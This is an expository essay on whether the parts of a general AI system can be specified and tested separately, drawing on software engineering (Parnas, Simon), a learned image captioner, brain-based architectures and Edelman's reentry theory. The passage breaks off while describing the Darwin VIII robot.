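# Modular decomposition of general AI systems: can the parts be specified and tested separately?

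## What it means to divide an intelligent system into modules

Modular decomposition is the division of a system into parts that people can design, build and test more or less separately and then connect. Engineers build most large systems this way, including telephone networks and operating systems. A general AI system, which handles a wide range of tasks instead of a single one, might likewise be built from modules for vision, language and planning. But in brains, many artificial neural networks and many probabilistic models, signals between the parts run in both directions. What one part does then depends on what the rest are doing, so it is unclear whether anyone can specify what that part should do, or test whether it does it, without including the rest.

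Some of the disagreement over whether modules can be specified and tested separately is about definitions. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Agent Design Space*, defines modularity as the extent to which a system decomposes into interacting modules "that can be understood separately". The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Release Notes* (2021) for its glossary define a component as "a part of a system that can be tested in isolation", which makes every component separately testable by definition. A less demanding definition, which leaves the question open, is that a module, or component, is a part of a system with its own internal workings and a defined interface to the rest. The interface is the set of signals or variables through which the module affects other modules and they affect it.

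### A small example from software

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) works through a program that makes a KWIC ("key word in context") index. The program takes lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From "red fox runs" it also forms "fox runs red" and "runs red fox", and it prints "fox runs red" first.

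One module of the program stores the lines, another produces the shifts, and another puts them in order. The line store has an interface of a few functions, such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns the character at position c of word w in line r. A specification defines the correct behaviour of a module. The shifter's specification could require that every circular shift of every stored line appears, that none appears twice, and that the user can trace each shift back to its original line. It would not include how the line store packs its characters into memory.

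A unit test runs one module by itself. The tester runs the shifter on "red fox runs" and checks that it returns the right three shifts. The shifter gets its characters from the line store, which another team may not have finished, so the tester writes a stub, a simple stand-in for the missing module. Here the stub is a few lines of code that hold only "red fox runs". Stubs can be very crude. In *Testing Stages* (2014), a set of course notes from Old Dominion University, the stub for a bid in an auction program gives every bid the amount 1.0, which is false but lets the rest of the code run. An integration test joins several real modules, such as the store, the shifter and the alphabetizer, and checks what they produce together. According to the textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics*, most developers put most of their testing effort into unit tests, and most testing in machine learning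 also concerns a single model in isolation.

Parnas was interested in where to divide a program. The conventional way was to draw a flowchart and make each processing step a module, with all the modules reading the same tables in memory. With that design, programmers who decide to stop packing four characters into each machine word must change every module. They need to change only the line store if it alone has access to the packing and the other modules use functions like CHAR. Parnas called his rule information hiding. The designer lists the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then gives each module one of them to hide from the others. Parnas found a design error of this kind in his own work. His first specification of the shifter fixed the order of the shifts, which excluded versions of the program that produce the shifts already in alphabetical order.

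Parnas expected modular design to let separate groups write modules with little communication, make drastic changes to one module without touching others, and study the system one module at a time. He also noted that dividing a program by the steps in its flowchart and dividing it by information hiding might produce the same program once assembled. The two methods differed in how they divided the work and in what each programmer had to know. So a system's code can be modular however much its parts depend on each other when it runs.

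### Nearly decomposable systems

The running parts require a different idea, which Simon (1962) supplied in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. The short-run behaviour of each part is then approximately independent of the short-run behaviour of the others. In the long run, a part's behaviour depends on the others "in only an aggregate way".

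Simon's illustration was a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Start with a jumble of temperatures. After some hours the cubicles in any one room agree, while the rooms still differ; after some days the whole building is at one temperature. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, and rᵢⱼ the rate at which heat passes between cubicles i and j per degree of difference, then (with cubicles of equal heat capacity)

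dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ).

If the coefficients rᵢⱼ are written in a square table with the cubicles of each room next to each other, the large numbers all fall in blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. For example, two rooms might have two cubicles each, with a coefficient of 1 per hour inside a room and 0.01 per hour between each cubicle and the one behind the wall. A temperature difference inside a room then decays with a time constant of about half an hour, while the difference between the two rooms' averages decays with a time constant of fifty hours. For most of that time, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperatures in the building.

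Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, gave the general result that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus a coarser system in which each subsystem is a single variable. For testing, this means that someone studying one room for an hour can ignore the neighbouring rooms. Over a week, they need a stub for those rooms, but it can be a single slowly changing temperature.

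The result applies only to systems that have the property, and Simon conceded that these are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems. He still thought they were common in nature, partly because complex things form faster from stable sub-assemblies, which he illustrated with a parable of two watchmakers. Whether a mind has the property is an empirical question that we can't settle with mathematics.

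### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean several things when applied to a module. A module has *programmatic independence* if people can write and replace its code without rewriting the other modules. The phrase comes from Nakamura, Nagai and Taniguchi (2017), who present *SERKET*, a framework for building large cognitive models for robots out of smaller ones. A module allows *separate specification* if someone can state what counts as correct behaviour for it without describing the rest of the system. It allows *separate testing* if its behaviour in isolation predicts its behaviour inside the whole system. Programmatic independence is often easy to establish, but it does not guarantee that a module can be specified or tested separately.

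*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses an image captioner, taken from work by Besmira Nushi and colleagues, that runs three learned models in sequence. A visual detector with a vocabulary of 1,000 objects gives confidence scores for what might be in the picture. A language model turns the detected words into 500 candidate sentences and scores each by how much it resembles a typical caption, without ever receiving the picture. A ranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks one. The models have full programmatic independence, because their interfaces are clear down to the data types and separate teams can build, deploy and improve them with whatever techniques they like.

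The system's modules have no separate specifications. Nobody can write down what makes a caption correct, which is why the builders turned to machine learning in the first place. In the competition for which they built the system, human judges rated the captions, and judges differ. What counts as correct is just as vague for each model inside the system. For one picture, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had found a blender where there was none, though with low confidence. The language model had accepted a sitting blender as plausible English, and the ranker had picked the sentence despite the low score. One could make a case that any of the three was at fault, and there is no agreed statement of what each should do that would settle the question.

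Testing the parts separately can also fail. The system captioned another picture "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though there was no computer. The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, deleting "computer" and raising the confidence for everything present to 1.0, which made the output perfect by any test of the detector alone. The caption got worse. It described a person in glasses holding the bear, but there was no such person in the picture. Kästner and colleagues guess that the greater weight on "glasses" favoured sentences that mentioned glasses, and that the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear in glasses. One picture shows only that this can happen, but that is enough to show that improving a part does not always improve the system.

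A program for computing taxes might have one component for income, one for deductions and one that writes the return. The return is either right or wrong. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies with the income component. Fixing a bug in the income component can expose another bug downstream, but that bug already existed, and the fix never makes the whole program less correct.

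Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software is rarely this tidy. Most specifications are informal or unwritten, and features that work alone can conflict, as call forwarding and call waiting did when both responded to the same call on a busy line. The textbook chapter *Thinking like a Software Architect* also warns that interfaces are "rarely fully specified". But a programmer can usually write a specification when one is needed. For a learned model, there may be no specification to write, because training fits a function to observations and, as *From Models to Systems* points out, it may not even be clear what counts as a mistake. The captioner is divided into modules that follow the steps of its flowchart, which Parnas advised against. A design that hid its decisions better might have made the models easier to replace, but it would not have defined a correct caption.

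### Which way the signals run

The captioner's models form a *feedforward* chain. If A computes f(x), then B computes g(f(x)), and nothing that B does reaches A. So a system does not need loops to get into this kind of difficulty. Loops make it worse, though, and they come in more than one form. In a *recurrent* connection the output of a part comes back as its input at the next step, which Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, writes as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). A *bidirectional* connection links two parts that each send signals to the other:

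aₜ₊₁ = f(aₜ, bₜ), bₜ₊₁ = g(bₜ, aₜ).

A bidirectional connection between parts A and B is always recurrent, because A's signals return to A through B. A part can also be recurrent on its own. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman built a theory of the brain around ongoing two-way signalling between parts, which he called reentry.

To test B in a feedforward chain, a tester can record A's output once and replay it, and the recording is a perfect stub. If the connection is bidirectional, the recording is wrong as soon as B behaves differently from the version used to make it, because the real A would have responded differently. The stub therefore has to react to B, and a stub that always reacted correctly would have to do everything A does. If A and B are nearly decomposable, the stub only needs to reproduce an aggregate of A's output. Bottom-up integration testing, as the Old Dominion University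 notes describe it, starts with the modules that call no others and works upwards, but a loop contains no such modules to start with.

Most large language models are transformers, stacks of layers that read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce one new token at a time. A standard transformer produces each token "through a fixed feed-forward computation", according to *Solve the Loop* (2026). A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but it receives nothing directly from higher layers. Higher layers affect lower ones only through the text, when the model adds the new token to its input and runs the whole stack again. In this sense, standard transformers "communicate across time only through discrete tokens" (*T^2MLR*, 2026).

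Looped transformers are the exception, because they run a fixed block of layers several times before producing any output. *LoopCD* (2026) works mainly with Huginn-0125, which has two layers at the start, a block of four that runs 32 times, and two layers at the end, so it performs 132 layers of computation with the parameters of eight. Several ordinary transformers that send each other messages form a system with bidirectional connections, even though each is feedforward for any single token.

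Probabilistic models have two-way traffic of their own. A model of this kind describes how data could have arisen, usually with the help of *latent variables*, quantities that the model infers and nobody observes. Say a robot sees an object and hears a word for it. The object's category, Z, is latent, and the model assumes that the look X and the word Y each depend on it:

P(X, Y) = Σ_Z P(X|Z) P(Y|Z) P(Z).

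*A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) describes how to split a large model into two modules at a latent variable that they share. The modules then exchange probabilities for that variable. In a robot, the variable might be an object's category, so that given only a word, the robot can infer the probable category and from that the probable look. Suppose the camera module gives "cup" 0.6 and "bowl" 0.4, while the other module gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two estimates and rescaling gives about 0.27 for "cup" and 0.73 for "bowl". In the scheme of Nakamura and colleagues, the camera module uses this combined estimate to settle its category and update its own parameters, so any earlier test of the module was run on different parameters.

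### The question and three answers

Can engineers specify and test the parts of a general AI system separately, when those parts influence one another in both directions?

Researchers disagree about whether intelligent systems can be divided into modules. Salatiello describes the typical modular system as having specialised parts that interact sparsely and work largely independently, finds this organisation in both the brain and engineering, and proposes it as a core principle for future AI. Schierwagen, in *Reverse Engineering for Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, restates Simon's two conditions and argues that brains and minds do not meet them. When interactions are strong and nonlinear, the state of almost any subsystem affects almost any other, and in his view such a system cannot be analysed into components.

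An intermediate answer is that the parts can be written separately but not learned or tested separately. Nakamura and colleagues keep their modules separate as programs but insist that the parameters have to be optimised "as a whole". Their claim is about learning, and it extends to testing only if what a module learns from its neighbours changes its behaviour enough to make the earlier test unreliable.

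## The case for building general intelligence from modules

The oldest argument for modules is that they make complex things faster to build. Simon illustrated it with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so if the phone rings before he has finished, the watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a subassembly that holds together when he sets it down. He combines ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. This takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, but when the phone rings he loses only his work on the current one.

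Suppose the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 while either man is adding a part. Tempus gets through a whole watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, about 43 in a million (Simon gives 44). Hora gets through a ten-part assembly with probability 0.99^10, about 90%. The number of parts a watchmaker can expect to add before he completes an assembly of n parts, counting the ones he loses, is

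N(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

This comes to about 2.3 million parts per watch for Tempus. For Hora it is 10.6 parts per assembly and about 1,170 per watch, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten attempts run to the full ten. He didn't think biologists should take the figure seriously. How fast the time grows with the number of parts matters more than the exact ratio. Doubling the watch to 2,000 parts would about double Hora's time and multiply Tempus's by about 23,000.

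Simon used the parable to argue that so many complex things in nature consist of parts within parts because the others did not have time to evolve. It is a good argument about assembly, provided that stable subassemblies exist and that unfinished things do fall apart. It has much less to do with function, because Hora's subassemblies only have to hold together on the bench, without doing what they will later do in the watch. A watchmaker can make a mechanical watch's balance wheel and escapement separately, but neither keeps time alone, because the swings of the balance wheel release the escapement and the escapement gives the balance wheel the pushes that keep it swinging.

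Another of Simon's examples bears more directly on testing. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly can expect to go through half of the 100^10 possibilities, or fifty billion billion combinations. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. The click serves as a unit test because it shows that one dial is right regardless of how the other nine are set. But the example depends on the defect, and the image captioner that Kästner and colleagues studied had no equivalent test for its parts. It is disputed whether the parts of an intelligent system can be tested separately, so the safe illustrates the benefit of such testing but doesn't show that it is possible.

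It is also unclear how far Tempus's trouble applies to machine learning. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting all its parameters a little at a time, and they can save a copy whenever they like, so an interruption does not force them to start over. The parable fits a large program written by many people better than it fits what happens inside a single network.

### Modules in engineering, evolution and brains

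Salatiello makes a broader argument, based on how many unrelated places modular organisation appears in. It starts with energy efficiency. Training the language model GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt hours, while a 20-watt brain uses about 3.15 megawatt hours in its first 18 years, roughly 400 times less. Salatiello thinks modularity partly explains the brain's efficiency.

Modular design lets engineers split a problem, replace one module with a better one, add or remove modules, and reuse old modules in new systems. Modularity seems to help evolution in a similar way. If an organism's traits depend on separate modules, a harmful mutation in one module is less likely to kill the organism, and a helpful mutation is less likely to do damage elsewhere. Salatiello cites simulations in which networks evolved modules when their environment kept changing but the sub-problems in it stayed the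 same. In other simulations, the environment stayed constant, and penalizing connections was enough for modules to evolve.

The human motor system is Salatiello's best example from the brain. Modules in the spinal cord hold reusable patterns of muscle activation, so the brain doesn't have to control every muscle individually. The cerebellum estimates the state of the body, the basal ganglia estimate costs, and the cortex drives the lower centres. A module that receives only the information relevant to its job can specialise in that job, and irrelevant changes elsewhere don't disturb it. If modules can also work without constant supervision, a failure in one won't necessarily spread to the others.

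A mathematical result supports a narrower version of the claim about learning. A function of eight variables might combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on up to a single output, forming a tree of seven nodes with two inputs each. To approximate such a function to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−8/m) units, where m measures how smooth the function is. A deep network whose wiring contains the same tree needs on the order of 7ε^(−2/m). With ε = 0.1 and m = 1, and ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million units against 700. The deep network needs far fewer units because each node handles only two variables. This reduction depends on the function having that structure and on the network's wiring matching it.

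The experiments in the review have the same limitation. Modular networks can handle new combinations of familiar subtasks well if the builders know how the task divides up and assign the modules accordingly. When nobody knows the structure in advance, which is the more realistic case, the modules often fail to specialise and don't consistently improve performance. Salatiello acknowledges this and calls for learning methods that find the structure on their own. Until such methods exist, modularity can't help much unless the engineer already knows the right decomposition, and nobody knows the right decomposition for general intelligence.

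Salatiello also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning method does best on every problem, and concludes that we should build specialised modules. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because the theorem averages over all possible problems, including an enormous number that would never arise in a world like ours. One general method could still do well on all the problems people care about. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" (2019) goes further and argues that progress in AI comes from general methods and more computing power, and that hand-designed structure tends to do worse. Salatiello replies that larger models cost more and use more energy, and that the supply of public text is running out. These are reasons to want an alternative to scaling, but they don't show that modules would work better, and large general models have continued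 to improve.

A more basic difficulty is that most of this evidence is about modular *structure*. Many large language models now contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small "expert" networks. An early version increased a model's capacity a thousandfold with only a modest rise in computation. That is a success for modularity, but the router and the experts learn together, and nobody writes down what any expert is for. The cerebellum wasn't built from a specification either. A system can get all the benefits in Salatiello's survey even if engineers can't specify or test any of its parts separately.

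### A plan for copying the brain's modules

The most detailed plan for building general intelligence from modules takes its list of modules from the brain. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation, has promoted the plan since 2015, and *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) describes the method. Its premise is that the brain's abilities come from a combination of learning machines with well-defined functions. Few people know enough about both neuroscience and software to copy that combination, so people who know neuroscience write a reference design, and programmers implement it without having to read the neuroscience.

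The design begins with a map of the brain's wiring, called the *brain information flow*. Its nodes are circuits, and its links are directed bundles of nerve fibres. The smallest node is a *uniform circuit*, a group of neurons of one type in one region. The method assumes that all the neurons in such a group send the same kind of signal, so the group can correspond to one variable in a program's interface. The map is not tied to any task. It uses human data for the neocortex, but much of the data for other regions comes from rodents and other primates.

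On top of the map comes a *hypothetical component diagram*, which gives each circuit a function and each link a meaning. Yamakawa calls it hypothetical because there is no guarantee that the brain works that way, and the project will store contradictory diagrams for the same circuit as long as each is plausible. Designers arrive at a diagram in three steps:

1. They collect the anatomy of a region, settle on the overall function it performs, and check that some arrangement of components could perform it.
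2. They list as many ways as they can think of to divide that function among the circuits on the map.
3. They reject the divisions that conflict with findings about the brain, behaviour, evolution or development.

Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, where the overall function is learning from reward. The diagram uses an actor-critic algorithm, in which one part of the program learns which actions to take and another learns how much reward to expect. Four circuits on the map match four components in the diagram. The matrix of the striatum corresponds to the component that calculates the value of each action. The substantia nigra pars compacta, which sends out dopamine, corresponds to the one that calculates the temporal-difference error. In the usual notation,

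δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the rewards expected from the old situation and the new one, and γ is a discount for delay. If an animal expected 2.5 units of reward, receives 1 and now expects another 2, a discount of 0.9 gives δ = 1 + 1.8 − 2.5 = 0.3. Things have gone slightly better than expected. The dopamine pathway on the map becomes the link that carries δ in the diagram.

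This example is favourable because researchers already had an algorithm that fitted the circuit. Yamakawa says that for most regions nobody knows the operating principle, and offers the three-step method to compensate. Researchers usually find out what a circuit does by looking for activity that tracks something in the environment, which works best near the senses and the muscles. Wiring data exist for almost the whole brain, but they are a weak guide when the region is small. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) warns that a narrow region with a simple network is compatible with too many functions, and advises designers to choose a reasonably wide one. Designers therefore often have to look at a part's surroundings to work out what the part is for. They may still be able to specify the part separately once they have finished, but nobody could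 have written that specification by studying the part alone.

### Stubs, unit tests and the trouble with learning

Once the diagram exists, programmers implement all its components and connect them. Yamakawa acknowledges that learning components often behave somewhat differently from what their designers imagined, and that the difficulty of controlling this "increases rapidly" when a system contains several of them.

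His remedy is *stub-driven development*. The programmers first build the entire system out of simple rule-based components that do not learn. Then they replace these one at a time with learning components, and adjust the system so that it approaches the behaviour in the diagram. For the basal ganglia, the first version might calculate action values from a fixed table that a programmer typed in. If the system starts to choose badly when a learning component replaces the table, the programmers know which change caused the problem.

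This is sensible engineering, and less drastic than testing a part by itself, because there is always a complete system around the new part. But it can't fully remove the problem it addresses. The first component to learn is surrounded by stubs that behave predictably. When its neighbours later learn too, their outputs change, so what the first component learned may no longer suit them, and the programmers may have to go back to it. How often that happens is an empirical matter, and probably depends on how closely each learned component imitates its stub.

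Yamakawa proposes four measures of *fidelity*, meaning how well the software agrees with the reference design:

| Measure | What it compares | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | The program's fixed structure with the wiring map | The whole program |
| Functional similarity | A component's behaviour during a task with the behaviour in the diagram | Unit tests and merging |
| Activity reproducibility | A component's behaviour during a task with features of real neural activity, such as its timing | Unit tests and merging |
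| Performance | The ability of the whole program | Integration test |

A project that applied all four would have a better specification for each part than the image captioner's builders had, because the diagram defines what the component should do and the brain provides an independent check. The word "unit" can mislead, though, because functional similarity and activity reproducibility both assess a component while a task is running. If the rest of the system is also running, a good score shows that the component works alongside those other parts, but separate testing requires more than that.

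Joining the pieces raises a similar question about specification. Different teams will build programs for different tasks, and some of their components will correspond to the same circuit. In *merge development*, programmers look for such pairs, which the shared map makes easy to find, and either keep the more faithful component or write a new one that combines the strengths of both. But Yamakawa notes that two components for the same circuit may perform different functions, depending on the diagram that each team followed, so each specification describes a circuit within a particular task. A component for general intelligence needs one specification that covers all the tasks, and the method does not yet explain how to find it when the task-specific ones conflict.

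### What the project has produced

Yamakawa's roadmap has four milestones: a wiring map of nearly the whole brain, a component diagram that covers it, integrated software, and a search for general intelligence by running and testing that software in a virtual environment. In its announcement of the method, *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021), the University of Tokyo expects the later work to consist mainly of joining modules from different projects and tuning them.

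The project has made the most progress on the designs. The Initiative's guide refers to an existing wiring data set for the entire brain, to which designers can add circuits. BRAES (2023), a public portal for submitting, reviewing and publishing reference designs, opened in February 2023. Reviewers check whether the literature supports the anatomy, whether the diagram fits the anatomy, and whether the components could together do what the region is supposed to do. Work continued in September 2025, when Yamakawa and Tawatsuji revised the manual for preparing the data. Some designs are quite detailed. Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues assigned a meaning to the output of each excitatory population in the cortex's standard microcircuit and offered the result as hypotheses for experimenters to test.

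Working software is harder to find. The most thorough worked example is the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. In *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) matched its circuits to methods that robots use to build a map while tracking their own position. They argued that the design was feasible because robots already run similar models, but they ran no new simulations. A University of Tokyo publication list includes a 2023 conference paper on implementing the hippocampal model and checking its effectiveness. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* describes another branch of the project, which plans to represent the whole brain as connected probabilistic models.

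The integrated system does not seem to be close. In May 2025, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues wrote in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems", and introduced a system for implementation and testing in response. Ten years is a short time for a small research community to build a brain, so this is not evidence that the approach fails. But until a large assembled system exists, nobody can compare how its components score alone with how they behave inside it, and the case for separate testing needs that comparison most.

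### General capability as a collection of services

A modular general intelligence need not copy the brain. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that general capability could come from a large collection of AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or suggesting designs for a machine part, with limited resources and time. No single system needs to have all the skills or broad goals of its own. The collection becomes general because some of its services develop new ones when people need something that no existing service provides.

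This is perhaps the most attractive version of the modular view, since it divides the work by what people want done and doesn't depend on any theory of how the brain divides its own. Services also communicate by request and reply, so an engineer can record and inspect each message even when messages go in both directions. However, a task can be bounded without being well specified, as the image captioner's three models showed.

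The agent systems of 2025 and 2026 partly resemble Drexler's picture. Salatiello describes agents built around a language model that makes the decisions, with separate modules for short- and long-term memory, choosing which experiences to store, and evaluating the model's choices. The agents also use outside tools for particular jobs, including calculators, document search, web browsers and programs that run code. These tools are services in almost exactly Drexler's sense. A calculator, for example, has a complete specification, and anyone can test it without the agent.

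The centre of such a system looks less like Drexler's proposal. One general-purpose model usually plans the work, chooses the tools and interprets the results, and it often delegates tasks to copies of itself with different instructions. The tasks are divided, but most of the general capability is in that one model, whereas Drexler expected it to be spread across the components. The interface for a delegated task is often a paragraph of English, which may not specify what counts as completing the task. Thoroughly testing a tool such as a calculator also does little to show whether the model will use it when it should.

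### Fixed meanings on two-way connections

All of these proposals have to deal with parts that influence each other in both directions. Yamakawa knows that the brain is full of loops, and one can assemble a reply to Edelman from the project's documents, though they don't present it as one. Two parts connected in a loop can still have a stable interface if each signal has a fixed meaning.

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's design guide requires each component that sends signals to have an "output semantics", the meaning that designers assign to its output from outside. The basal ganglia illustrate how this is supposed to work. The error δ changes the action values, which affect what the animal does and therefore the next reward and the next δ. Despite this loop, δ always means "better or worse than expected", so one programmer can write the component that calculates it while another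 writes the component that uses it. Each component's specification has to define what its incoming and outgoing signals mean, but it doesn't have to describe what the other component computes.

Taniguchi and colleagues modeled the hippocampus with a type of probabilistic model that does not allow loops. To remove the loops, they assigned every connection either to *generation*, which predicts signals from their hidden causes, or to *inference*, which works back from signals to causes. A signal that returns to its source arrives one time step later, so the loop becomes a sequence of steps.

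The guide also distinguishes between a circuit's *capability*, which is what it can do, and a *requirement*, which is what a system needs it for. In reciprocal inhibition, two groups of neurons suppress each other, and the inputs determine which group wins. The guide maintains that the circuit keeps this switching capability in any larger circuit that contains it. Choosing between two actions is a requirement, and the circuit can satisfy it if its inputs represent those actions. The capability can be specified without referring to the rest of the brain, but the requirement depends on what the incoming signals mean.

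This reply is strong on specification, because two-way wiring doesn't by itself prevent anyone from stating what each part should do. It is weaker on testing. Testing f on every possible sequence of inputs would remove the need for a stub that reacts like the real neighbour, but this is infeasible for most components. Ten input signals with 100 levels each already have as many combinations at a single moment as Simon's safe has settings. The tester has to choose a sample, and the inputs that matter are the ones the real neighbour will produce in response to the component under test. Fixed meanings also don't guarantee that components will work well together. A heater set to 23 degrees and a cooler set to 19 can use the same temperature scale and still run against each other all day.

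When components are learned, designers also have to keep the meanings of the signals between them fixed. A programmer who writes the δ component by hand can make sure that it outputs the temporal-difference error. If two components are trained together only to maximize the animal's total reward, the signal between them could stop being that error and come to carry whatever mixture of information most helps the other component. Designers can train the component against the correct value of δ, but only if they can calculate that value independently, and they have no formula for the correct output of most brain regions.

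## The case from neuroscience: reentrant signalling ties parts to the whole

The plan to copy the brain's modules can work only if designers can write down what the signals between them mean. According to Gerald Edelman, the signals between brain areas have no fixed meaning.

Edelman had shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, and his 1978 theory of the brain resembles immunology. The immune system produces an enormous variety of antibodies in advance and then makes more of the ones that happen to fit a germ. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, argued that brains also work by selection, because the fine wiring of individual brains varies far more than any engineered machine could tolerate, and because the world doesn't come divided into labelled objects, so an animal has to form its own categories. He thought the brain lacked the reliable wiring and agreed code that a computer needs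 to follow instructions.

In Edelman's theory, selection acts on neuronal groups, collections of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Development produces many variants of these groups, and no two brains end up with the same ones. Experience then strengthens the connections that led to useful behaviour and weakens others. Because this happens in many areas at once, the areas have to be kept consistent with each other, and Edelman proposed that reentry does this.

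### What reentry is

In reentry, brain areas send signals in both directions along the nerve fibres that link them. *Reentry* (Edelman and Gally, 2013) defines the process more precisely as two local populations of excitatory neurons stimulating each other at the same time. The loop runs between populations, so a single neuron doesn't have to receive a signal back from the neuron it signals to.

Edelman insisted that reentry differs from what engineers call feedback. In control theory, a feedback signal measures the gap between the desired output and the actual one, and it travels back along its own path to correct the error. The error signal δ in Yamakawa's diagram of the basal ganglia is close to this kind of signal. Someone has decided beforehand what the signal means and what the part that receives it should do. Reentry has many parallel paths, no preferred direction and no predefined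 input or output, and its signals acquire their significance through experience. If Edelman is right, nobody can specify a part on a reentrant path in advance. At best, they could describe what the part had come to do in one individual after learning.

Edelman and Gally describe several sets of long-range fibres. Fibres in the corpus callosum connect matching places in the two halves of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Others connect each area of the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays most sensory signals. Association fibres connect different areas within one half of the cortex. Brain scans show where a bundle of association fibres runs, but not which way its signals travel. In the few cases where researchers have traced the direction by other methods, most bundles carried signals both ways.

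Edelman and Gally also call the connections between areas in the association network "very sparse". Sparse links between densely wired areas are roughly what one would expect in a nearly decomposable system. A few fibres can have a large effect, so the anatomy doesn't settle whether the brain is nearly decomposable, but it doesn't support the idea that everything in the brain is connected to everything else. Researchers have also rarely, if ever, described reentry in invertebrates, so bees may find their way home without it.

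### Coordinating areas without a controller

The visual cortex has separate areas that specialise in colour, shape and motion. When a red aeroplane flies past a grey cloud, people don't see a grey aeroplane and a red cloud. Yet no single area seems to collect all the features and assign each to its object. Researchers call this the binding problem. Body movement poses a similar puzzle, because at least six areas in the frontal lobe send signals directly to the spinal cord.

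Edelman's solution relies on timing. Suppose one area responds to an object's colour and another to its shape. The object activates a group of neurons in each area at the same moment. Connections between groups that are active together grow stronger, so when the object appears again, each group makes the other more likely to fire, and they soon fire in step. A second object produces its own rhythm, out of step with the first. Neurons that respond to features of the same object therefore fire together, and no third area has to match the features up. Inhibitory connections let one pattern of activity suppress competing patterns, which helps the cortex settle on a single response.

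Experiments on cats gave this some support. Edelman cites recordings in which neurons in widely separated parts of the visual cortex oscillated together about 40 times a second while a moving bar was in view. Two objects produced two separate patterns. The two hemispheres also oscillated in step until the experimenters cut the corpus callosum.

Later evidence was less favourable. Thiele and Stoner (2003) recorded from a motion area in monkeys that were watching overlapping stripes, which looked either like one moving pattern or like two. The neurons were no more synchronised when the stripes looked like one pattern than when they looked like two. The corpus callosum is also an awkward example for the theory. Cutting it abolished the correlations between hemispheres, but Edelman and Gally report that people and animals without an intact one seem nearly normal. They contrast it with the fibres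 between the cortex and the thalamus, which animals need to survive. We therefore can't tell how much a set of fibres matters from the fact that they run both ways.

### The simulations

Edelman and his colleagues tested the theory with models. In a 1991 simulation, two identical patterns of vertical bars overlapped while moving in different directions. The neuronal groups that responded to one pattern were active for about ten milliseconds, then fell silent while the groups for the other pattern became active. Edelman reports that the correlations in these early models disappeared when the researchers disrupted the connections that produced them.

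Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1992), in *Reentry and the problem of integrating multiple cortical areas*, built a much larger model. It had nine visual areas in three streams (shape, colour and movement), reentrant links within and between the areas, a reward system and a motor system. It learned to make simulated eye movements towards preferred objects. It could distinguish two or more objects in a scene wherever they appeared, although it had no executive area. Edelman concluded that reentry and correlated timing were sufficient to solve the binding problem. Even if they are, other mechanisms might also be sufficient.

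The model's world was also easy, because its objects came from a limited set and were all the same size, as Seth, McKinstry and colleagues pointed out in *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*. They responded by putting a simulated nervous system in a robot, Darwin VIII. The main paper on it is *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2004), and the team's patent, *Mobile brain-based device for use in a real world environment* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2009), describes it in detail.

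Darwin VIII had wheels, a camera and two microphones. Its nervous system had 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections. Each unit stood for about 100 neurons and had a firing rate and a phase, the point in a cycle at which it fired. The visual areas were modelled on a pathway in the primate brain. V1 and V2 responded to colours and to lines at particular angles in small patches of the image, V4 did the same over larger patches, and IT responded to combinations of features almost anywhere in view. Signals also ran back from IT to V4 and from V4 to V2.

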